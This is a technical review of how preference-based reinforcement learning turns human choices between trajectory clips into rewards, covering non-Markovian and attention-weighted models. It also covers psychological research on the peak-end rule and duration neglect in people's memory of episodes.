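# Non-Markovian and attention-weighted models of human preferences between trajectories

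## How a preference between two clips becomes a reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. From many such picks, a program estimates a reward, a number that scores what the agent does at each moment. The agent then learns to collect as much reward as it can. The method suits tasks such as a backflip, where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it.

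Inferring a reward from a person's choices between clips requires an assumption about how their judgment of a whole clip depends on the moments in it. The standard model assumes that people add up a value for every moment and favour the clip with the larger total. Non-Markovian models let a moment's value depend on what came before it, and attention-weighted models let some moments count for more than others.

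### An agent, a key and a treasure

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) give an agent a small navigation task in a flat space with two zones, one holding a treasure and the other a key. The agent gets a reward for reaching the treasure only if it has already been to the key. Each attempt lasts at most 100 time steps.

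The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent receives at each step, which in this task is the agent's x and y position. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a move. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action given the state, and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually a second or two of video. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Learning algorithms often discount this sum, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup> for some γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

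A state has the *Markov property* if it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. In this task, the agent's position is enough to predict its movement, because where it goes next depends only on where it is and which way it moves. The reward also depends on where the agent has been. Two agents can stand at the same spot on the treasure, and only one earns a reward because it passed through the key zone fifty steps ago. A reward like this is *history-dependent*, or non-Markovian, and no step reward computed from position alone can reproduce it.

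Adding a third number to the state to record whether the agent has the key makes the reward Markovian again. This repair is easy, but it requires knowing what to add. Early and colleagues call the missing information a *hidden state*, a summary of the past carried forward from step to step. They point out that it can belong to the person watching rather than to the environment, since that person's response to the present moment may depend on what they have already seen, and in that case nobody has a list of the numbers to add.

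### From clips to labels

Before 2017, researchers had applied learning from trajectory comparisons mostly to small problems with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks and gave it the form it still has.

The agent, which performs badly at first, produces some trajectories. A program selects pairs of segments from them, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. A person watches each pair as two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". This choice is the *label*. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds over an average pair. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". The program fits the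 reward model to the labels gathered so far, the policy trains on the model's output, and the improved policy supplies new clips. These steps run at the same time, so the reward changes slightly while the agent learns from it.

The contractors' written instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they had seen in it. For the Atari games, the contractors were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In the key task, a labeller who followed that rule would not know whether an agent walking onto the treasure held the key unless the clip showed the pickup. The instructions therefore keep history from before the clip out of the labels by design, but they don't exclude history within it.

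One instruction specified how to combine moments. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to bring its tip near a target, the instruction was to rank a clip where the tip is near for a while and then far for a while below one where it stays at a middling distance throughout. An additive rule can produce this ranking if the penalty grows faster than the distance. For example, if one clip spends half its time at distance 0 and half at distance 2, and another stays at distance 1, their average distances are equal, but their average squared distances are 2 and 1, so the steady clip ranks higher. Labels collected under such an instruction are weak evidence of how people combine moments when nobody tells them how, and in this task the labeller was one of the researchers.

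### From labels to a reward

The reward model is a neural network r̂ that reads the state and action at one step and puts out a *step reward*. To connect step rewards with labels, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write σ<sup>1</sup> and σ<sup>2</sup> for the two segments and R<sup>1</sup> and R<sup>2</sup> for the sums of their step rewards:

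$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R^1}}{e^{R^1}+e^{R^2}}, \qquad R^i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the person chooses the first segment. The formula is the *additive model*, and a model that outputs such a probability is a *preference predictor*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call R the segment's partial return and write the same formula as a logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−(R¹−R²)</sup>), which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

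Suppose each segment has only three steps. In the first the agent walks up to the treasure, and the current reward model gives its steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.5. In the second it wanders about for 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.5. Then

$$P = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}} \approx \frac{4.48}{4.48+1.65} \approx 0.73$$

so the model expects about 73 people in 100 to choose the first clip.

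Fitting consists of adjusting the network until predictions like this one agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the *cross-entropy loss*, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. If the person in the example chose the first clip, the pair adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If they chose the second, it adds about 1.31. Labels that the model gave a low probability add more to the loss and so have a larger effect on the network's training.

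Because a segment's total reward is a plain sum, the loss has the same slope with respect to each step reward in the segment. A label preferring the first clip therefore pushes its step rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 upward equally, even if the person decided entirely on the last step. The network can learn which moments matter only by training on many different pairs in which they recur.

Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards, because adding a constant to every step reward changes no prediction when both segments have the same length. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and keeps any prediction from exceeding 0.95. With 700 labels, their agents nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 labels, which took less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot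 learned to do backflips. Atari games were harder, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level when trained on human labels. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to judge.

The scheme has changed little. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most methods in the field follow the 2017 framework closely, adding only ways to save labels or improve policy learning. Other work from 2026 mostly changes what surrounds the formula. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry predictor to each user. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to do the labelling. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carry preferences learned on some robot tasks over to new ones, and they also start from summed step rewards. Their network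 averages its descriptions of the steps over the whole segment, so shuffling the steps would not change the result.

### Fixed data and scripted labellers

Much of the research on preference models uses *offline* reinforcement learning, which the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as finding the best policy possible from a static dataset of recorded behaviour. This is harder than learning by interaction because the agent cannot test actions that are missing from the recordings. Once in use, it may also meet states that the recordings never covered, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the main bottleneck. In the preference version, people label their preferences between some pairs of segments from the dataset. The reward model fits those labels and assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an ordinary offline algorithm then learns a policy from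 the recordings and their rewards.

Fixed datasets let researchers compare preference models on the same recordings, but fixing the labels in advance can leave the learned reward incomplete or inaccurate. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, while the agent went on exploring, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with fixed datasets. On two simulated walking-robot tasks, Bradley-Terry rewards bunched toward the middle of the range and matched the true rewards poorly, which led to worse policies. Held-out accuracy and policy score are therefore worth distinguishing. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of human labels, kept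 out of training, that a preference predictor gets right. The *policy score* is how well an agent performs the task after training on the learned reward, and it depends on the learning algorithm and the data as well as on the preference model.

Human labels are slow to collect, so many experiments instead use a *scripted labeller*, a program that has access to the true reward of a benchmark task, adds it up over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued for such programs because they are fast and because a known reward allows exact scoring of the trained agent. They also thought that a flawless script was unrealistic, so they wrote versions that make mistakes 10% of the time, declare ties, skip pairs in which neither segment shows anything good, or give more weight to recent steps. Two leading algorithms at the time performed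 well with correct labels but often badly with mistaken ones.

The basic script makes no errors, but its more serious flaw for studying how people judge clips is that it is programmed to add up rewards. An additive model's success in predicting its labels is therefore no evidence about people. Early and colleagues also used a script, but theirs took the key into account and labelled each trajectory with its return as a number instead of comparing trajectories. Those labels can test whether a model is able to recover a history-dependent reward, but not whether people have one. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared human and scripted labels and found high rates of disagreement in every task it checked. In a maze, for example, the human labeller considered the agent's heading, which the script did not take into account. The labellers were the researchers themselves,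 who knew the tasks well, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Attention

Several of the rival models rely on the *transformer*, a neural network for sequences that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Its central operation, *attention*, lets each position in a sequence draw on the others in unequal amounts. The network turns every item, which could be a word or a time step of a segment, into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update one item, the network multiplies that item's query with every item's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per key. It then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps the scores from growing too large.

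The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the weighted average of the values. With only two items, softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to steps instead of whole clips. A *causal* version prevents each step from drawing on later ones, so the output at step 10 depends only on steps 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues use a causal layer to make step rewards depend on history, and a non-causal layer to give each step an *importance weight*, which is how much the step counts in the judgment of the segment.

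Christiano and colleagues had left room for both changes. They noted that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and their Atari model already took four at a time as input. In another footnote, they observed that summing rewards without discounting could amount to assuming that the person does not care when things happen within a segment. That may be close enough to the truth for clips of a second or two. It is less obviously so when someone has to compare a ten-second clip of a robot that walks well but falls over in the last second with one of a robot that limps steadily throughout, because people may not judge a clip by adding up its moments.

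## Adding up rewards: three assumptions and what dropping each one means

Adding up step rewards is simple and mathematically convenient, but it may seriously misdescribe how people judge trajectories. Bewley and Lecue (2022) raised this concern about their own reward learner, which relies on such sums, in an appendix to *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*.

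The additive model assumes that the reward for a step doesn't depend on earlier steps, that every step counts equally, and that a segment's score is a sum over its steps. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold, but the term "non-Markovian" tends to obscure the differences between them.

### Three departures from the plain sum

Write G(σ) for the score of a segment σ with H steps, the number that enters the Bradley-Terry formula. In the additive model it is the plain sum of the step rewards r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). Dropping the assumption about history changes what the step reward can read:

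$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) starts from this general form and treats the Markovian reward as a special case, in which any two histories that end with the same transition earn the same reward at that point. The key task breaks only the Markovian assumption, since its steps still count equally and the score is still the sum of their rewards.

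Unequal weights leave the step reward as it was and multiply it by a number that depends on the step's place in the segment:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose a robot holds a cup, and a step is worth 1 if the cup is upright and 0 if it is tilted. If a person gives the second of two steps double weight, they score "upright, then tilted" at 1 and "tilted, then upright" at 2. The additive model must predict an even split between these clips because they contain the same steps in a different order.

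Finally, some other aggregation rule f can replace the sum:

$$G(\sigma) = f\big(r(s_1, a_1), \ldots, r(s_H, a_H)\big)$$

Suppose a robot is supposed to press a button, and a viewer cares only whether it did so at all. To this viewer, one press is as good as two and better than none. The maximum of the step rewards matches these preferences if a press is worth 1 and any other step 0, but no sum of step rewards does. For one press to tie with two, a press would have to be worth the same as a step without one, and then one press would also tie with none. Giving each position in the segment a fixed weight doesn't help, because the same argument applies at every position.

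In practice, some tasks fit either description, a reward that depends on history or unequal weights on the steps. In the Timer task of Early and colleagues, each step on the treasure earns −1 up to step 50 and +1 after that. They count the task as non-Markovian because the agent's position does not include the time. But a reward that ignores history gives the same scores if it is 1 for any step on the treasure, with a weight of −1 on the first 50 steps and +1 on the rest. The overlap is larger if weights can depend on the content of the segment, as they do in the model of Kim and colleagues. A weight of 1 on treasure steps that follow a key pickup, and 0 on treasure steps that don't, would reproduce the key task with no history in the reward.

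### Why no reward on position fits the key task

Take four clips of equal length in which the agent passes through the same spot halfway. In the first half it either goes through the key zone or makes a detour that misses it. In the second half it walks either onto the treasure or into an empty corner. Let k and d be the summed step rewards of the first half with the key and with the detour, and let t and e be those of the second half with the treasure and with the empty corner. The additive model then gives these scores:

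| | Then treasure | Then empty corner |
|---|---|---|
| Key zone first | k + t | k + e |
| Detour first | d + t | d + e |

A person who understands the task prefers fetching the key and then getting the treasure to getting the treasure without the key, so k + t > d + t, which means k > d. The same person is indifferent between fetching the key but getting no treasure and getting neither, so k + e = d + e, which means k = d, and no reward values can satisfy both conditions.

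This proof assumes only that the reward is computed from each step alone, so a larger network or more labels would not help. Discounting would not help either, nor would weights that depend only on a step's position in the clip, because they change k and d in the same way in both comparisons.

Suppose 90% of people choose the key clip when the treasure follows and 50% choose it when the empty corner follows, with equally many labels of each kind. The additive model must give both comparisons the same probability, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest at 70%, the average of the two rates. This makes k larger than d by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the learned reward function gives the agent extra reward for visiting the key zone even if it never goes near the treasure.

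The proof depends on this indifference. If the viewer slightly preferred the agent that fetched the key but gained nothing from it, perhaps because it seemed to be making progress, an additive model could predict the direction of both preferences correctly by assigning a reward to the key itself. The error would then show only in the strength of the preferences, which takes many more labels to measure than their direction.

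Using scripted labels, Early and colleagues trained a network that read one position at a time to predict returns in the key task. Its mean squared error was 7.8, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three networks with a memory.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

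Their example for trajectories has two states, which the agent visits in turn, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The good trajectories use a different action in each state, and the bad ones use the same action twice. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same four state-action pairs as the two bad ones, so the two pairs of trajectories have the same total return. The good trajectories therefore cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones. The key-task proof works in the same way, by recombining the same halves. Abel and colleagues also mention a more natural case, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's coordinates. Any single move is acceptable there as long as it matches the others.

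They also showed how to check whether a suitable reward exists. Each required comparison between trajectories becomes a linear inequality in the unknown step rewards, and a linear program, a standard method for solving such inequalities together, either finds a reward or shows that none exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In experiments on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although randomly drawn tasks are a poor guide to how often people's preferences are inexpressible.

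According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), three papers have since given necessary and sufficient conditions for expressing particular types of task. Abel and colleagues' theorem holds for a fixed state description, and they left open what happens when the reward can depend on the history or the state description can be changed to accommodate it.

### Adding memory to the state

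Planning researchers worked on that repair in the 1990s. Their standard model, the *Markov decision process*, has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward that depends only on the present. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) kept the states and actions but let the reward depend on history, which they described in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "previously" and "once". In the key task, the rewarded condition would be "on the treasure now, and once in the key zone". Their algorithm turns such a description into an ordinary Markov decision process with more states, which standard methods can solve.

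*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the construction with a two-state process. A condition p is false in one state and true in the other, and the agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. The equivalent process has four states, because each original state is split by whether p has already been true. The actions and their probabilities are unchanged, and every path earns the same rewards as before. The best policy for the larger process is therefore also the best for the original, where following it takes one bit of memory. The same construction applies to the button-presser's viewer, because "Did it press the button at all?" is a maximum over steps that can also be written as a plain sum in which only the first press earns a reward.

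A memory h has to do two things. It must contain enough to determine the reward, and its next value must follow from its present value and the current step. In the key task,

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent is in the key zone at step } t \\ h_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

starting from h₀ = 0, and the reward is h<sub>t+1</sub> on the treasure and 0 elsewhere. The updating requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee within five steps of a request. A bit meaning "someone asked within the last five steps" would determine the reward, but nobody could update it, since it does not record when the request expires. The memory has to count the steps since the request.

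Whether a reward is Markovian thus depends partly on what the state records. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, which is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Early and colleagues tested a minimal case in which a number counts as reward only if a switch is on. A network without memory learned the reward when the data recorded the switch's position, but failed when the data recorded only whether somebody had just pressed the switch.

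The whole history would always work as a memory, but it is far too large to be useful. An agent with five actions and 100 steps has about 10<sup>70</sup> possible action sequences, and it will hardly ever see the same one twice. Even with a compact memory, each added bit can double the number of states. The 1996 algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set of states, but it has to list them one by one. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) instead adds memory variables without trying to minimise them, and relies on the planning method to ignore the irrelevant ones.

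All these methods start from a written description of the rewarded behaviour. A preference learner has only labels, so it must infer what to remember as well as what to reward.

### Any score can be written as a sum

Once a step reward can read the whole history, the assumption that people add up rewards no longer has any content. Take any rule G that gives a segment a score, however strange, and write σ<sub>1:t</sub> for the first t steps of the segment. Set the score of an empty segment to 0, and let each step's reward be the change in score that it brings about:

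$$r_t = G(\sigma_{1:t}) - G(\sigma_{1:t-1})$$

Adding up these rewards leaves only G(σ), because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, if the rule is the maximum and the step values are 2, 5 and 3, the running maximum is 2, 5 and 5, and the rewards are 2, 3 and 0. They add up to 5, the maximum step value.

Another solution gives the last step the entire score and every other step nothing, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 5. (When all segments have the same length, the history is enough to tell which step is the last.) There are infinitely many other solutions, because the labels concern only complete segments. The scores of the opening stretches can be any numbers without changing the total.

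A sum of rewards that depend on unrestricted history can therefore represent any way of combining the moments of a clip. It fits a viewer who judges by the worst moment, and even one who judges by what the agent seems about to do next, a habit that Bewley and Lecue suspected was common. It cannot fit a viewer whose opinion of a clip depends on which other clip it appears with, because G gives each clip the same score in every pairing. To be testable as a model of people, the sum needs a restriction on the history, such as a memory of only a few numbers. Early and colleagues used a memory of two numbers in their networks.

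Their results also illustrate the freedom in the step rewards, since a model can predict judgments of whole trajectories well and still be badly wrong about individual steps. One network learned to predict only the return of a whole trajectory, and the researchers then computed step rewards from the change in its prediction at each step. Another learned step rewards and added them up. On the Timer task, the first network predicted returns better, with a mean squared error of 3.2 against 7.3, but the error of its step rewards was about 102, against 0.26 for the second network. Early and colleagues think the first network's step rewards were probably so inaccurate because its training never involved them.

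### The same labels with different weights

Importance weights are subject to the same ambiguity. Suppose a model gives three steps rewards of 2, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the segment scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2. A second model gives the same steps rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 2.4 and weights of one third each, and the segment again scores 1.2. In the first model the last step is mediocre but important, while in the second it is excellent and no more important than the others.

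In the model of Kim and colleagues, a step's weight can depend on later steps but its reward cannot, so the weight cannot always be multiplied into the reward as in this example. Each step's reward can still be defined as the change in score when that step is added. For any weighted model, there is therefore a model with equal weights and history-dependent rewards that gives every segment the same score, and so has the same probability for every pair and the same held-out accuracy. We cannot tell the two models apart by collecting more preference labels, and a large attention weight is not in itself evidence that a person based their judgment on that step.

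The ambiguity can affect what the agent learns, because Kim and colleagues use the weights only when fitting the labels and then train the policy on the step rewards alone. In the example, the first model would reward the agent most for the early steps, and the second would reward it most for the last.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of problem for Markovian rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two rewards produce the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues consider this harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. The results might not be the same if an agent receives the rewards without the weights.

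Restricting the model can make the weights recoverable from the data again. In the cup example, the step rewards ignore history and the weights depend only on a step's place. If the weights are 1 and 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose "tilted, then upright" over "upright, then tilted", and that 95% will choose a cup that is upright throughout over one that is tilted throughout. These two percentages are enough to calculate the ratio of the weights. However, the estimate is only as good as the restrictions, which are assumptions about people that can be only partly tested with the same labels.

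### History in the world and history in the viewer

In the key task, the relevant history is a fact about the world that the state description leaves out. In other cases, the history affects how the viewer judges what comes next. After seeing a robot stumble, someone may judge its next few steps more harshly than they would otherwise have judged the same steps.

Early and colleagues call the choice between these two interpretations "a matter of taste", because the mathematics is the same. They require only that the hidden state does not affect what happens next in the environment. Their examples include a gymnastics judge who can recognise but not define the point where one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, the owner of a robot assistant whose needs and moods vary from day to day, and a holidaymaker whose star rating depends mostly on a few moments of the trip.

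The equivalence holds for fitting a model to a given set of labels, but not for predicting what would happen if the clips were presented differently. If the key matters because of what it does in the task, a viewer who sees only the second half of the clip, with an icon showing that the agent has the key, should judge the treasure the same way as someone who saw the pickup. An effect of memory or mood should instead depend on how the clip is viewed. Bewley and Lecue relied on this when they showed their clips side by side, on a loop and without a time limit, hoping to reduce the influence of the most intense and most recent moments.

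The two cases also call for different fixes. If the state lacks a fact, such as the key, engineers can add it, and the agent should clearly take it into account. If the history affects preferences through the viewer's memory, it is less obvious that the agent should learn to cater to that effect.

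## Peaks, endings and duration in people's memory of episodes

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared how people feel during an episode with how they rate it afterwards. Participants typically report how pleasant or painful the episode is every second or every minute, then rate the whole episode with one number when it ends. The researchers then look for an aggregation rule that turns the series of reports into that number. If people added up the moments, more pain at the end of a painful episode could only make their overall rating worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, call this principle temporal monotonicity, and people's ratings often violate it.

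### Peak-end rule, duration neglect and recency

The *peak-end rule* is the finding that people rate a remembered episode largely by its most intense moment and its last. In the simplest version, the rating is the average of the two. *Duration neglect* is the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people rate it afterwards. *Recency* is the tendency of later moments to count for more because they are fresher in memory.

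In a 1992 experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman recount, Varey and Kahneman showed participants series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given by another person every five minutes during an ordeal such as listening to loud drilling. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. Summing the ratings predicts the opposite, with totals of 19 for the longer series and 15 for the shorter one. Averaging the peak and the end predicts the participants' judgment, with 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one, but so does averaging all the ratings, with 4.75 and 5. A preference for the longer ordeal is therefore evidence against people summing discomfort, but it does not show that they single out the peak and the end.

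The strict peak-end rule implies duration neglect because it scores an episode from only two moments. The weaker claim that the peak and end matter most allows length to have some effect. In Varey and Kahneman's data, the peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments, and length accounted for a small but reliable 3% more. Duration neglect can also occur without the peak-end rule, because someone who averages all moments equally also ignores length. Someone whose memory of each moment fades at a steady rate would show recency but would give little weight to an early peak.

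An ending can also matter for reasons other than recency. In her dissertation research, Fredrickson had participants talk with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the relationship would end that day, while others expected to continue on another day. Participants' feelings during the last conversation closely matched their impression of the whole relationship only if they thought it was over. The last conversation was equally recent for both groups, so recency cannot explain the difference.

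### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

In the first of Fredrickson and Kahneman's two film studies, 32 students watched six pleasant and six unpleasant clips, including penguins diving off a glacier and a medical film of an amputation. The content of each clip stayed much the same throughout. Half the students saw a given clip at full length, between 64 and 125 seconds, and the other half saw roughly the first third. While watching, they moved a knob to show how they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. Afterwards they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

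Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised the average rating only from about 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. Two of them, a puppy playing with a flower and waves breaking on a beach, got lower ratings at full length, although viewers' feelings stayed positive throughout the waves clip and almost to the end of the puppy clip. The longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings, 65 against 55, but viewers also felt worse as these clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for feelings at the peak and at the end, the correlation between length and rating was close to zero. Viewers had noticed the difference in length, and on average estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

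The same study is weaker evidence for the importance of endings. For the unpleasant clips, feelings at the peak and at the end correlated at 0.91, and adding the end to the peak barely improved predictions of the ratings. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling over each clip, but set it aside because it added no new information. Their results therefore support duration neglect better than they support a special role for peaks and endings.

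In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put 32 male students through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which most students still found unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. When asked which trial they wanted to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, though it contained all the pain of the short one plus the extra 30 seconds. Kahneman and colleagues regard this choice as a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after the first 60 seconds would have chosen to keep his hand in the water.

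The choice depended on how much discomfort fell at the end of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point meter during the last half minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. Most of those who misjudged the lengths saw no difference between them, and only six students thought the long trial had been shorter. Judgments of which trial lasted longer correlated only 0.16 with the choice. In a replication without the meter, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, so the live ratings did not cause the effect. As with Varey and Kahneman's number series, however, a plain average of discomfort could lead to the same choice if the last 30 seconds hurt less on average than the first 60.

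Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, a procedure that breaks up stones in the body. According to Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) in *Mental effort and discomfort*, patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and recalled their total pain within an hour of the procedure. Peak and final pain predicted the recalled total well. Adding other measures, mainly average pain, improved the prediction slightly but reliably. The length of the procedure was unrelated to the recalled total.

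Correlations like these cannot show that a milder ending changes the memory, because patients with a mild ending may differ in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one with a prolonged ending, in which the tip of the instrument rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before the doctor removed it. Patients did not know which version they were getting. Pain in the final three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the prolonged ending and 2.5 without it. On a ten-centimetre line, patients later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 with the prolonged ending and 4.9 without it. About five years later, 53% of the prolonged group and 48% of the ordinary group had returned for another colonoscopy. This difference could be chance, though it became statistically significant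 after adjustment for medical history and findings. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* considers whether it is ethical to prolong a procedure deliberately to improve how patients remember it.

The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of a procedure, but it doesn't show which rule patients use. Based on the pain reports, the two groups' ratings should differ by about 0.45 points if patients averaged the peak and the end, and by about 0.2 if they averaged every minute. Both predictions assume that patients used the pain scale and the rating line in the same way. The observed gap was 0.5, which is closer to the peak-end prediction, but the sampling error is too large to rule out 0.2. Across individual patients, average pain over the whole procedure predicted the later rating best, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the peak,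 0.33 for the final minutes and 0.32 for the first three minutes.

### Peak and end against the plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with the later rating (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which corresponds to about a third of the variance in ratings. The beginning, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability all predicted ratings less well, and duration had essentially no effect. However, the plain average of all moments had an effect comparable to that of peak and end.

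The two predictors are hard to separate because an episode with a worse peak and ending usually has a worse average too. Hsu and colleagues designed a task that weakened this correlation. In it, 401 participants added pairs of numbers in blocks of about a minute, and the hardest block never came first or last. The number of blocks varied randomly from five to nine, so length did not depend on difficulty. Participants rated their discomfort after each block, then rated their total discomfort a few minutes after the task. The correlations with this final rating appear below, next to those from the films and the colonoscopy trial.

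| | Peak | End | Average | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrickson and Kahneman, pleasant clips | 0.77 | 0.70 | – | 0.13 |
| Fredrickson and Kahneman, unpleasant clips | 0.76 | 0.66 | – | 0.25 |
| Redelmeier and colleagues, colonoscopy | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Hsu and colleagues, mental arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

The film correlations compare several clips rated by the same viewer, while the other rows compare different people. Some people give higher numbers than others on any scale, both during an episode and afterwards, which raises all the correlations between people's ratings. It may raise the average's correlation most, because an average of many reports measures someone's rating habits more reliably than any single report. In Hsu and colleagues' regressions, peak and end both predicted the final rating, and the average and the first block added only a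 little to the prediction.

In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) had 54 students listen to 11 unfamiliar songs and report the intensity of their emotions as they listened. The average intensity had the most influence on the rating of a whole song, but the peaks and the end also contributed substantially. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that listeners keep a running average in which some moments may count for more. In a preference model, this would be an average with unequal importance weights, rather than a rule that uses only the peak and the end.

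A recent experiment supports the importance of peak and end more clearly. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn four or eight words with a phone app, with expected durations of about 1.6 and 3.2 minutes. The students' overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of peak and end, but at only 0.31 with the average over all pages. However, the students rated each page afterwards, while watching a recording of the session, so their overall impression may have influenced these ratings. The longer task did not produce reliably different ratings, but with 16 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

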